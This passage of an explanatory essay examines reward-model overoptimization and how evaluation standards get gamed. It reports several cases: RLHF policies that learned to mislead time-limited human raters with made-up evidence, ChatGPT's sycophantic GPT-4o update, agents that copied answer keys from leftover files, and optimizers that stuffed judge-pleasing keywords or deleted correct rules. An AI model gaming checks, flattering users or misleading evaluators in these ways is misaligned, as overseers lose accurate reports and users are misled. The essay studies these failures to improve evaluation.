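Bell-curve noise alone can't explain the fall after the peak, because the gold score would keep rising with the reward model's score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the extremal variant, in which the policy writes responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Kwa and colleagues point to errors that depend on value, since the responses with the largest errors may also have features that people dislike. The two explanations are compatible. Kwa and colleagues also allow that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed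 errors that the open ones lacked.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh labels during optimization. If a developer splits the same total distance *d* into *k* equal stages, the final gold score rises by β*d* log *k*, so each doubling of *k* would add about 0.69β*d*. They assumed that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up, but they did not test the estimate with actual retraining. Even on these assumptions, retraining wouldn't recover what the developer loses to ordinary noise.

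A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits win rates judged by GPT-4 for methods without a separate reward model, with about half the error of a quadratic fit. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but it didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse. The rise and fall therefore isn't limited to the 2022 setup, but developers shouldn't expect the 10-nat figure from GPT-3 models to hold for current ones.

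### What happens to the features a standard leaves out

The proof by Skalse and colleagues applies more widely than curves fitted to particular models. It implies that almost any imperfect standard can be gamed if policies can act at random, but it doesn't establish how much harm the gaming would do.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2020 where optimization ends up when a proxy leaves something out. The philosopher Neth restated and criticized their argument in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). The model describes the world as a list of features, such as how many tests a fix passes and how readable it is. True utility depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them, and Neth calls the rest "unmentioned". Each feature has a minimum level, and increasing any feature uses more of a limited budget.

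According to the theorem, if optimization settles on a state that maximizes the proxy, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its lowest level there. To prove this, suppose readability is still above its minimum. The optimizer could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy, then use the freed budget to pass more tests. The proxy would rise, so it can't have been at its maximum.

Neth works through an example with two features, *x* and *y*. True utility is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x*, neither feature can go below zero, and the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Neth's features are happiness and beauty, but they could equally be test performance and readability. The best affordable state has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Suppose the world starts with both features at 3. The optimizer can raise *x* for free until it uses up the budget, after which every further gain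 in *x* reduces *y*:

| *x* (the proxy) | *y* (unmentioned) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The proxy improves in every row, while true utility rises and then falls below its starting level. Most of the damage happens while the proxy improves very little. Over the last two steps, *x* gains only 0.25 and *y* loses 2.

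The theorem by itself doesn't show that minimizing the unmentioned features is bad, since some of them may hardly matter. To show this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It concerns the states that reach a given level of true utility and fit the budget, ignoring the minimum levels of the features. For every level of utility, the set of these states must be closed and bounded, so that no feature can rise or fall without limit within it. Given Compactness, any proxy can lead to any amount of harm if some unmentioned feature has a low enough minimum.

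Neth objects that this condition is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It is too weak because the minimum may not be low enough to make the world worse off. If the example starts with both features at 2, compactness holds, but maximizing the proxy raises true utility from 4 to 4.25 because *y* can't fall below zero.

Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit. Suppose we convert *x* + *y* to a number between 0 and 1 with the σ function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The order of the states doesn't change, and the optimizer still sacrifices all of *y*. But every state now has a utility above zero, so the set of feasible states with a utility of at least zero includes ones in which *y* is minus a billion, and compactness fails.

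Neth proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum, so the state that maximizes the proxy can't be the best one. The example meets this condition from either starting point, because *y* is 3.32 in the best state.

Actual Balance requires that some feature the proxy omits starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. When this condition holds, maximizing the proxy leaves the world worse off than doing nothing. It holds when both features start at 3, because the starting state is worth 6 and no feasible state without *y* is worth more than 4.25. It fails when both start at 2.

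Neth defines two kinds of loss that follow the same distinction. The ideal loss compares the final state with the best possible state, and in the example it is about 2.4 from either start. The actual loss compares the final state with the starting state, and it is 1.75 for the start at 3 and −0.25, a small gain, for the start at 2. A developer who says that a standard has failed could mean either kind of loss.

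Actual Balance seems plausible for the coding assistant. Fixes are at least somewhat readable today, and users would probably prefer today's fixes to completely unreadable ones that pass a few more tests. The condition requires only that states can be ordered from worse to better, so nobody has to put a number on readability. Someone must know that readability matters and that the standard omits it, but a developer who knew this could also start measuring it.

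All of these long-run results describe the state in which the proxy has reached its maximum. They don't establish how quickly a policy gets there, or whether it does. Neth acknowledges this and says that estimating the speed would take stronger assumptions about the path. In the example, an optimizer that stopped at an *x* of 3.58 would have improved the world. A developer who picks the best of 64 responses from a fixed policy may never get past that point, while one who trains for months against the same tests may go well beyond it. Neth suggests stopping when true utility starts to fall, but this would help only if someone could detect the fall.

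### Agreement before selection as a guide to what follows

A developer who compares standards by their accuracy on pairs of responses can choose the one that holds up worse under selection. In the earlier example, the score with bell-curve errors ranks the more valuable of two random responses higher 75 percent of the time. The score with heavy-tailed errors does so about 80 percent of the time, because half of its errors lie between 1 and 1.41 and hardly affect the order. The developer would choose the heavy-tailed score and then gain almost nothing from best-of-1,000.

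Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, looked for this problem in trained models. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served as the gold standard for the other nine, giving 90 pairs of a gold model and a proxy. They measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of response pairs, and optimized a policy against the proxy. They compared the policy's gain in gold score with the gain from optimizing against the gold model directly.

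A proxy's accuracy helped predict the policy's result. The rank correlation between them, where 1 would mean that both produce the same order, was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But proxies with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results. As selection increased, the gold model's score barely fell when that model was trained on unaltered labels, but clearly fell for nearly all proxies when 15 percent of its labels were reversed.

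Wen and colleagues found that comparing five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for reinforcement learning. Their design may make accuracy look more predictive than it would be in real use. They created the differences between the models by reversing labels at random, whereas raters who fall for smooth explanations repeat the same mistake.

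A judge's scores can correlate with quality overall and still be a poor guide to which response to a given prompt is best. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) examined 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate responses with stored quality labels, and GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels, which many teams would consider acceptable. Yet choosing the highest-scoring response achieved only 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have produced. The judge picked the best of the four responses 32 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

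Most of the agreement between the judge and the labels came from differences between prompts. Some prompts led to poor responses from every model, and both the judge and the labels reflected this, but that agreement doesn't help anyone choose among four responses to the same prompt. Within a prompt, their correlation was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs were ties.

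The bell-curve model suggests why the second correlation is the one to watch. In that model, the share of the possible gain that a developer achieves equals the correlation between score and value among the candidates. With equal amounts of value and error, both are 71 percent. Landesberg's results for five judges on a smaller set of 500 prompts come close to this rule:

| Judge | Correlation across all responses | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain |
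|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Changing the question put to a judge can bring out more of what it can detect. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare two responses directly instead of scoring each one alone, ties fell from 60 to 4 percent of pairs, and the share of the possible gain achieved rose from 21 to 61 percent. But direct comparison did worse than separate scoring in a test with four candidates and a fixed budget for the judge's work.

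These figures cover a single round of selection with a fixed judge, so they exclude any loss from a policy that adapts to the judge. Landesberg also acknowledges that the stored labels are proxies for quality. The choice of test responses can also make a judge look much better than it is. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful responses to the original 5,000-prompt test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the possible gain rose from 21 to 67 percent, although the judge was no better at telling the good responses apart.

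## What has happened when people, outcomes and stronger judges became the target?

When a policy is trained against a standard, its scores on that standard rise whether it is improving or gaming the standard. To tell which is happening, evaluators need a second standard that was not used to train or select the policy, such as readers with more time or a longer list of tests.

### Raters with three minutes per question

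Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran a direct experiment on human raters. (A different team with the same surname trained ten reward models on partly reversed labels.) They had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answer questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model had to choose one of two possible answers and argue for it. They trained one version against a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on such arguments, and another against a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena.

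Afterwards, 35 paid evaluators judged arguments from before and after training without knowing which was which. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They could consult the passage but had three minutes. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. In a programming version, a policy was trained to pass two simple tests per problem. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to judge each program.

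| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three setups, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, evaluators choosing between two answers ended up wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. A few careless people can't explain this, because between 71 and 90 percent of the evaluators, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after training, and they spent at least as much time on each item as before.

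Changes in the model's arguments may explain this. Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which was easy to spot. After training, it stuck to one answer and supported it with more convincing made-up evidence, including statistics.

Real people approved of the policy's answers more often, which wouldn't have happened if it had only exploited quirks of its reward model. It must have found weaknesses that the reward model and the evaluators shared, so much of the problem lies in the intent gap. Giving labelers more time doesn't seem to solve this. The labelers for the first reward model had no time limit, and that setup produced the largest rise in wrong verdicts.

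Wen and colleagues also trained a policy directly on correctness. Its answers became more accurate, and when it was wrong it fooled evaluators far less often. So reinforcement learning itself doesn't seem to have made the other policies misleading. But the models were small and are now old, and evaluators had only three minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, so the percentages probably don't carry over to current assistants or to readers who take more time.

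### Thumbs-up clicks in ChatGPT

A similar gap affected ChatGPT users in 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model had become too flattering and even supported delusions and destructive ideas. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also fueled users' anger and urged impulsive actions.

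The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI doesn't describe retraining the model without the clicks, so we can't tell from its account how much they contributed.

Before launching the model, OpenAI ran offline evaluations that generally looked good, though none of those required for launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Its A/B tests also looked good. In these tests, a small number of users try the new model, and the company compares their clicks, preferences and usage with those for the old one. Some expert testers, however, thought that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions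 and launched, a decision it described a week later as "the wrong call".

OpenAI's A/B test put the finished model in front of real users, but it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which were already part of the training reward. This made the test less independent than it seems, because an answer that earns a thumbs-up for being agreeable in the training data will probably earn one in the test too. OpenAI had in effect selected by the same standard both when training the model and when deciding to release it.

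Users also complained, so the episode doesn't show that experts understand users better than users understand themselves. Users who complained could draw on several days of answers, or on a screenshot of the same praise for somebody else's bad idea, whereas a click records a reaction to one answer just after someone has read it. OpenAI could also consult its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.

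### Votes on a public leaderboard

Developers also select whole models by people's votes. Visitors to Chatbot Arena choose between answers from two unnamed models, and the site turns their votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. A high rank brings attention, so a company with several candidates has a reason to release the one that scores highest there.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million of these comparisons and found that the site let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know how either company chose which variant to publish.

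To measure how much such a choice can raise a score, they secretly submitted two identical copies of an 8-billion-parameter model. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points. If that margin is a 95 percent interval, the standard error is a little over 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

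This loss comes from ordinary noise. It misleads leaderboard readers more than it hurts the company, because the model the company releases is still as good as its other copies. Real variants are not identical, however. Two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, and part of that difference may reflect voters' actual preferences.

Training on the site's data had a much larger effect. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models with the same training budget but different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70 percent increased the win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on ArenaHard, a set of test prompts drawn from the same kind of conversations. Performance on other tasks improved little.

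It exposes a gap only for some readers, though. A model that has improved at what Arena visitors ask may well serve them better. But the rank misleads a developer who takes it as a sign of general ability and buys the model to fix export jobs.

Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, according to the study's estimates, but the study doesn't establish that either company trained on it. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses. The experiment with identical copies is hard to dismiss on those grounds, because anyone with access could repeat it.

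### Expert panels

OpenAI's testers sensed a problem with GPT-4o that didn't show up in the clicks. But nobody had trained the model to please those testers, so this doesn't show that experts would be a safer standard if they became the target.

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much time expert judgment takes and how consistent it is. The researchers recruited 47 professionals in finance, marketing, business and product management, who wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own work in Europe. Each question came with a checklist of five to ten things a good answer should do. Six models answered, and two experts in the field graded every answer without knowing which model wrote it. Grading the six answers to one question took about five hours, and the whole study took more than 4,000 hours.

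An answer passed if it met at least 60 percent of the checklist and scored at least 3 out of 5 on a general rubric. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, passed on 56.9 percent of the questions. The researchers had human experts' answers to 33 of the questions, and these passed 92.4 percent of the time.

That gap is probably too wide. The people who wrote the human answers had also written the questions and checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. They also had to rewrite each question or checklist until answers from a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60 percent of the items on average, as scored by another model, which took about 30 attempts. This process favors questions on which models lose points, including for missing items that only the author may have thought of. A model judge's scores had therefore shaped the expert standard before any expert graded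 an answer. The ranking of the six models is less likely to depend on this, although the screening may have lowered scores more for models that resemble Haiku.

Experts also disagreed a good deal. Arnal and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. For two experts ranking the same answers, it was 0.34, which means they put 67 percent of pairs in the same order if there were no ties. Rankings based on the checklists agreed slightly more, at 0.43.

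The judge model DeepSeek v4-Pro agreed with individual experts (Kendall's coefficient 0.47) more than the experts agreed with each other. The researchers call this an artifact, because the judge exaggerated differences. It gave Fable 5 an average of 4.54 where the experts gave 4.14, and Mistral Large 2.72 where they gave 3.04. But exaggeration alone can't raise Kendall's coefficient, which depends only on order. A judge that ranked the six models in much the same order on every question could raise it, even if it missed what was unusual about a particular answer.

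None of this is evidence of a policy gaming an expert panel. The *EuroExec* experts graded finished models and nobody trained on their verdicts, while OpenAI overruled its testers instead of training on their impressions. It is still unknown how reliable a panel would remain if a policy were trained on its verdicts. Disagreement on a third of pairs would give a policy some room to please one particular panel. Five hours per question also gives a developer a strong reason to train on something quicker, such as the checklist or a judge that imitates the experts, which then becomes the target.

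### Tests and answer keys

In the programming version of the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the policy misled people through tests, even though tests aren't affected by fatigue or flattery.

There weren't enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the researchers watched how people check code and found that they wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore gave the policy a reward of 1 for any program that passed the two simplest tests available, and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. By the usual check of agreement with people, the two simple tests were a better standard than the full test suites, which averaged 34 tests per problem and had a correlation of only 0.49 with the same verdicts.

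After training, some programs passed every test that the evaluators wrote on the spot but failed tests in the full suites, although the policy had never seen the evaluators' tests. In one example, the trained policy's program passed 26.8 percent of the full suite, while the original model's program passed 58.3 percent. The trained policy's program still did better on the evaluator's own tests, because the original program tended to fail the first one. Incorrect programs also became harder to read after training, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. The reward did not include readability, and as readability declined, evaluators had to rely more on their own few tests.

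The policy trained on full correctness misled people less, which suggests that better tests help. But its accuracy was measured with the same kind of tests used to train it, so the reported improvement would look the same even if those tests missed something users care about.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a blunter case from several months of using language models to improve other models' prompts for contract review, compliance checks and code assessment. In early runs, the agents could browse folders that still held results from earlier evaluations. Some agents found the expected answer for the current case there and copied it. They scored 100 percent on a suite of 47 contract cases. With the old files removed and no tools available, the same prompt scored 68.1 percent, or 32 cases.

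A mistake in the test suite exposed the agents' cheating. One case required them to flag the period in a standard preamble as a fatal compliance violation. No honest reader of the contract would do this, so an agent that passed the case must have seen the answer key. The report now recommends including such impossible cases on purpose.

That case was a faulty test rather than a gamed one. A faulty test misgrades honest work. One of the compliance checks, for example, compared the passage an agent quoted with the passage a human reviewer had marked. The agent passed if the shared words made up at least half of all the different words in the two passages. Suppose the reviewer marked a clause of 40 different words and the agent quoted only the 18 that matter. The overlap is 45 percent, so the agent fails, though a person would accept the quotation. This error makes the agent's score too low,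 whereas the agents that copied the answer key had scores that were too high. A test suite can contain both errors, and they may partly cancel in the total.

Selection can turn a faulty test into a gamed one, even when no one intends it. In the same project, a program converted reviewers' feedback into labels by searching for a certain string. When the string was missing, the program labeled the clause as compliant, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. An agent correctly flagged an agreement that lacked required tax clauses, but the faulty label counted this as a mistake. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the score but made the agent worse.

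The two problems need different fixes. Correcting the label fixes the tax case, but it would not have stopped the agents from copying answers, because most of the labels there were already correct. Stopping the copying required removing the agents' access to the files.

### Judges as the target

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* also describes a judge making a mistake much like the one with the catch-all in the export job. A code library contained production passwords and silently discarded all parsing errors. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised the error handling as defensive. It had evidently processed the relevant lines, since it described them, but it judged them wrongly, so telling it to read more carefully wouldn't necessarily fix the mistake.

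An optimizer found another weakness in the compliance suites, where a judge compared each agent's explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily, so the optimizer made the agent begin every explanation with boilerplate full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The agent's precision in identifying defects, which served as the independent check, didn't change.

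One response is to improve the judge by fitting its instructions to real outcomes. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* tried this on simulated customer-service tasks, where a program can compare the final state of a database with the correct one. The fitted rubric had a false-pass rate of 11.5 percent, compared with 17.3 percent for a general rubric. This is a reduction of one third, although the paper calls it "roughly half", and the whole difference comes from three attempts by the agent. Overall agreement with the outcomes didn't differ significantly between the rubrics. Nobody trained an agent against the new rubric, so the result doesn't show whether the advantage would last if agents were selected for scoring well on it.

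The contract-review project also tried to improve its judge of code quality, over six rounds. The judge rated 54 code directories from 1 to 5, and each round changed its instructions. The counts below follow from the percentages in the report:

| Round | Change | Exact matches with the reference rating | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 of 54 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 of 54 | 0.69 |
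| 3 | Score caps for one kind of memory leak | 25 of 54 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 of 54 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for unclosed event subscriptions | 23 of 54 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 of 54 | 0.57 |

The report concludes that rewriting a rubric helps only up to a point, and that constraining the order of the output helps beyond it. If the judge writes its score first, it then produces reasons to fit that score. This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is weak because Round 6 matched only three more directories than the original rubric, and each figure comes from a single run.

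The reference ratings are also weaker than they look. Senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 directories. A model tuned to imitate them rated the other 39, so a language model filled the role that the report warns against giving one, as the report admits. On a tuning set of 15 directories, apparently the ones with human ratings, the final judge matched the reference rating for 12 (80 percent). That leaves 16 matches among the other 39 (41 percent). The report attributes the drop to overfitting, but the source of the ratings also changes between the two groups, and these figures can't be used to separate the two causes.

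### Fixed rules in place of judgment

After these failures, the report recommends treating the judge's verdicts as advice and basing the final decision on deterministic checks. The catch-all would pass some such checks, and the policy trained on two simple programming tests is a counterexample, from a real experiment, to relying on them.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026) give a more extreme example in *Better Call Reward*. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was a fixed formula based on the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the response, not on whether the answer was right. During training, the reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50 percent to 7.2 percent.

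Nearly all of that fall came from missing answers. The prompt asked for a last line with a yes or a no, and the share of responses that had one dropped from 90 to 10.9 percent. When the model did answer, it was right 65.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.6 percent before training, though only about 35 answers remained. The formula rewarded length up to about 308 words, but each response was cut off at 256 tokens. Responses grew until they reached that limit, leaving no room for the last line. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the effect comes from this cutoff and how much from a learned habit of not committing to an answer. Testing the same model with a higher limit would help settle this.

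They had also built a diagnostic, the Confidence Theater Score, to flag responses that look like expert legal writing whether or not they are right. It is another fixed formula that uses the same three features with different weights, and in practice the score depends mostly on length. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the diagnostic could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. It could hardly do so before training, when higher scores went with slightly fewer correct answers. A separate rule checked whether citations had a plausible form. It passed all 12 case names that the software found in a smaller test set, five of which were the same name, *Boxx v. Long*. Only a search of a case database could show which of these cases exist.

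The answer key exposed the collapse, but how bad it looks depends on how missing answers are scored. Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a score that gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Their test results imply an average of about 0.10 before training and 0.03 afterwards, a small loss, because the model had hardly been better than guessing. A client who would rather get no advice than a random guess might well prefer this score. Both scores are deterministic and use the same correct answers, but they give quite different pictures of what went wrong.

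The contract-review project provides a counterexample. In an early version of the calibration loop, the optimizer replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then lacked the expected ratings, and the software filled in a 3 for each one without warning. A constant 3 was closer to the experts' ratings than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the selection rule promoted the placeholder. Every step after the judge's reply followed fixed rules, yet a person had to find the mistake.

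*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* now recommends a system that runs fixed checks on each proposed change, asks a language model to review it, and then reruns the evaluation suite. The system keeps the change only if the pass rate hasn't fallen. The paper counts 13 rejections and reversals by fixed rules over about 50 rounds, though elsewhere it credits one of them, the empty rubric, to a human audit. Six of the 13 were changes that passed both the fixed checks and the review but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 percent.

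The reruns were clearly useful. But on the suites with free-form answers, a judge decides whether each answer passes, so any error in the judge's verdicts carries over into the comparison of pass rates, even though the comparison itself is deterministic.

The evidence supports only the narrower claim that removing an agent's access to the answer files works whatever the agent writes, and that a good rule blocks the shortcuts its author anticipated. The report acknowledges that such checks catch only what someone has listed.

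### How people found the gaps

Most of these failures came to light because someone applied another standard. Readers without a time limit disagreed with readers who had three minutes, and results from 34 tests contradicted results from two. The exception was the 17-point difference between two identical copies of a model on Chatbot Arena. Identical copies are equally good by any standard, so the difference had to be error, and nobody needed to know how good the model was. But comparing identical copies finds only random error, because if voters liked flattery, both copies would gain from it equally.

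These cases can't establish how often standards fail, because a failure gets into a paper only if a second standard reveals it. Every standard in the published failures would therefore have needed another to correct it whether gaming is rare or common, so this pattern isn't good evidence for the regress argument.

They do count against the strongest version of the validation regress. The standards that exposed the gaps were imperfect, and most were not a higher kind of standard than the ones they corrected. The untimed readers, for example, were still people reading a passage, and they only had to be right on the questions the hurried readers got wrong. Chisholm's clear cases can correct a method that nobody has validated in much the same way.

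The decay regress is better supported by these cases. Once a standard has exposed a failure, developers have good reason to start selecting models by it. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and would block releases over problems with a model's behavior. That is a sensible response to a bad launch, but later models now have to pass those evaluations to be released, which puts the evaluations under selection pressure too.

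## Does a standard last longer if it is only used for checking?

OpenAI could train models to score well on its new sycophancy evaluations. It could instead leave them out of training and use them only to decide which finished model to release. Or it could choose a model by other means and look at the results once, after the decision. OpenAI's promise to block bad launches commits it to using the evaluations on finished models, but doesn't rule out training on them too.

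A natural reply to the decay regress is to keep a standard out of training and selection and use it only to check the result. During training, a standard's scores adjust the policy many thousands of times. When developers choose among finished candidates, the scores only affect which one they keep. If developers look at the scores once, after choosing, the scores affect neither the policy nor the choice, so no policy can adapt to the standard.

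### Rejecting models that fail

A thought experiment that alignment researchers debated online in 2025 shows how much the choice can matter. A developer has a long list of ideas for training a model, and one in ten produces an aligned model, meaning one that really serves human intent. The developer also has a test that 90 percent of aligned models pass and 90 percent of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to get around, because a tiny change to a misaligned model that fails would make it pass without making it aligned.

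Suppose the developer uses the test only at the end of training, throws away any model that fails and tries another idea at random. Out of 1,000 ideas, 100 produce aligned models, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 produce misaligned models, and 90 of those also pass. Half of the passing models are aligned, compared with a tenth of all models. On average, the developer would train between five and six models to get one that passes.

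Suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. Training then pushes every model toward passing, and the tiny change is the easiest way for a misaligned model to pass. Nearly all models pass, and only about 10 percent of them are aligned, the same share as with no test. The 50 percent figure follows arithmetically from the setup, but the 10 percent figure is only a plausible estimate, because nobody can be sure how the penalty would change training.

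One example compares two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. The first asks strangers in the street to translate a sentence, and whoever first manages it probably speaks French. The second puts up a poster offering the money for a translation, and the first person to walk past uses ChatGPT to produce it.

Rejecting models that fail helps much less when aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If one model in 100 is aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, about 2 percent of the passing models are aligned. The author concedes that the outlook is bleak in this case.

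### When training on the test is better

A published reply points out that training on a test can change two things, and that the example lets only one of them change. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule reads:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})}$$

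The middle fraction gives the odds that training produces an aligned model in the first place. The last fraction measures how informative a pass is. In the example these are 1/9 and 9, which multiply to even odds. Training on the test lowers the last fraction, perhaps all the way to 1, but it may also raise the middle one. The last two rows of this table use invented numbers:

| | Aligned, of all models | How much likelier aligned models are to pass | Aligned, of passing models |
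|---|---|---|---|
| Test kept out of training | 10% | 9 times | 50% |
| Training teaches only how to pass | 10% | No likelier | 10% |
| Training also helps a little | 20% | 2 times | 33% |
| Training also helps a lot | 40% | 2 times | 57% |

The reply suggests that training might help early on, when a model may be too weak to fake an answer and its values may still be unsettled. Rewarding honest answers could then make it more honest, whereas a more capable model might only learn to look honest. A test that rewards models for confessing few mistakes can also do harm, because a mostly aligned model that admits its small faults may score lower than a misaligned one that never admits any.

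Cost also matters, because a developer who can afford only one enormous training run can't keep throwing models away, and may gain more from a better first attempt than from a more informative test. Neither training on the standard nor reserving it for checking is always better. If the developer of the coding assistant trains on a test that counts rows, the resulting model might be careful with data in general, or it might write blank rows.

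### Attempts that fail together

The 50 percent figure also depends on the attempts being independent, which critics of the example doubt. The same community produces all the ideas, and many training runs differ only in a few settings. Many ideas may work if alignment is easy, and perhaps none will if it is hard.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is a 10 percent chance that every idea works and a 90 percent chance that none does. A randomly chosen idea still has a 10 percent chance of working, and if the first model passes the test, it still has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. But a developer who keeps trying until a model passes will eventually get one, because a tenth of misaligned models pass. Over the whole procedure, that model has only a 10 percent chance of being aligned.

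The number of failures before the pass now matters. After one failure, a passing model has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, and after two failures the chance is about 1 percent. If the attempts were independent, the chance would be 50 percent after any number of failures. Real attempts probably fall between these cases, so a developer who reports that a model passed should also report how many failed before it. The reply recommends using a good test on cheap trial runs to learn which training ideas to abandon.

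### The best of 100 equal models

Developers usually look for the highest-scoring model instead of stopping at the first one that passes. This makes the winning score misleading even when no model games the standard.

Suppose that 100 candidate versions of the coding assistant each fix 80 percent of all bugs, and that the developer scores every candidate on the same 1,000 bugs. The standard error of each score is

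$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.013,$$

or 1.3 percentage points. If the candidates make their mistakes independently, the best of 100 scores will be about 2.5 standard errors too high on average. The winner appears to fix about 83 percent of bugs but really fixes 80 percent. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Similar candidates fail on many of the same bugs, which makes the gap smaller.

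As with the identical copies on Chatbot Arena, picking this winner does the developer no harm, but the 83 percent misleads anyone who compares it with last year's 81 percent. Scoring the winner on 1,000 new bugs removes the bias. For this reason, the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that researchers should ideally keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Another textbook, *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), recommends keeping several test sets, so that after each round of a series of benchmark challenges, the old test set becomes a validation set, which developers may use to choose among models, and a new test set replaces it.

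The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 100 equal candidates to 10,000 would raise it from about 3 points to about 5.

### Learning from earlier scores

This slow growth assumes that the developer finishes all the candidates before seeing any scores. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts this with adaptive reuse, in which the developer sees how earlier models scored before designing the next one. Each score reveals a little about the test set, and the developer can use that information in the next model.

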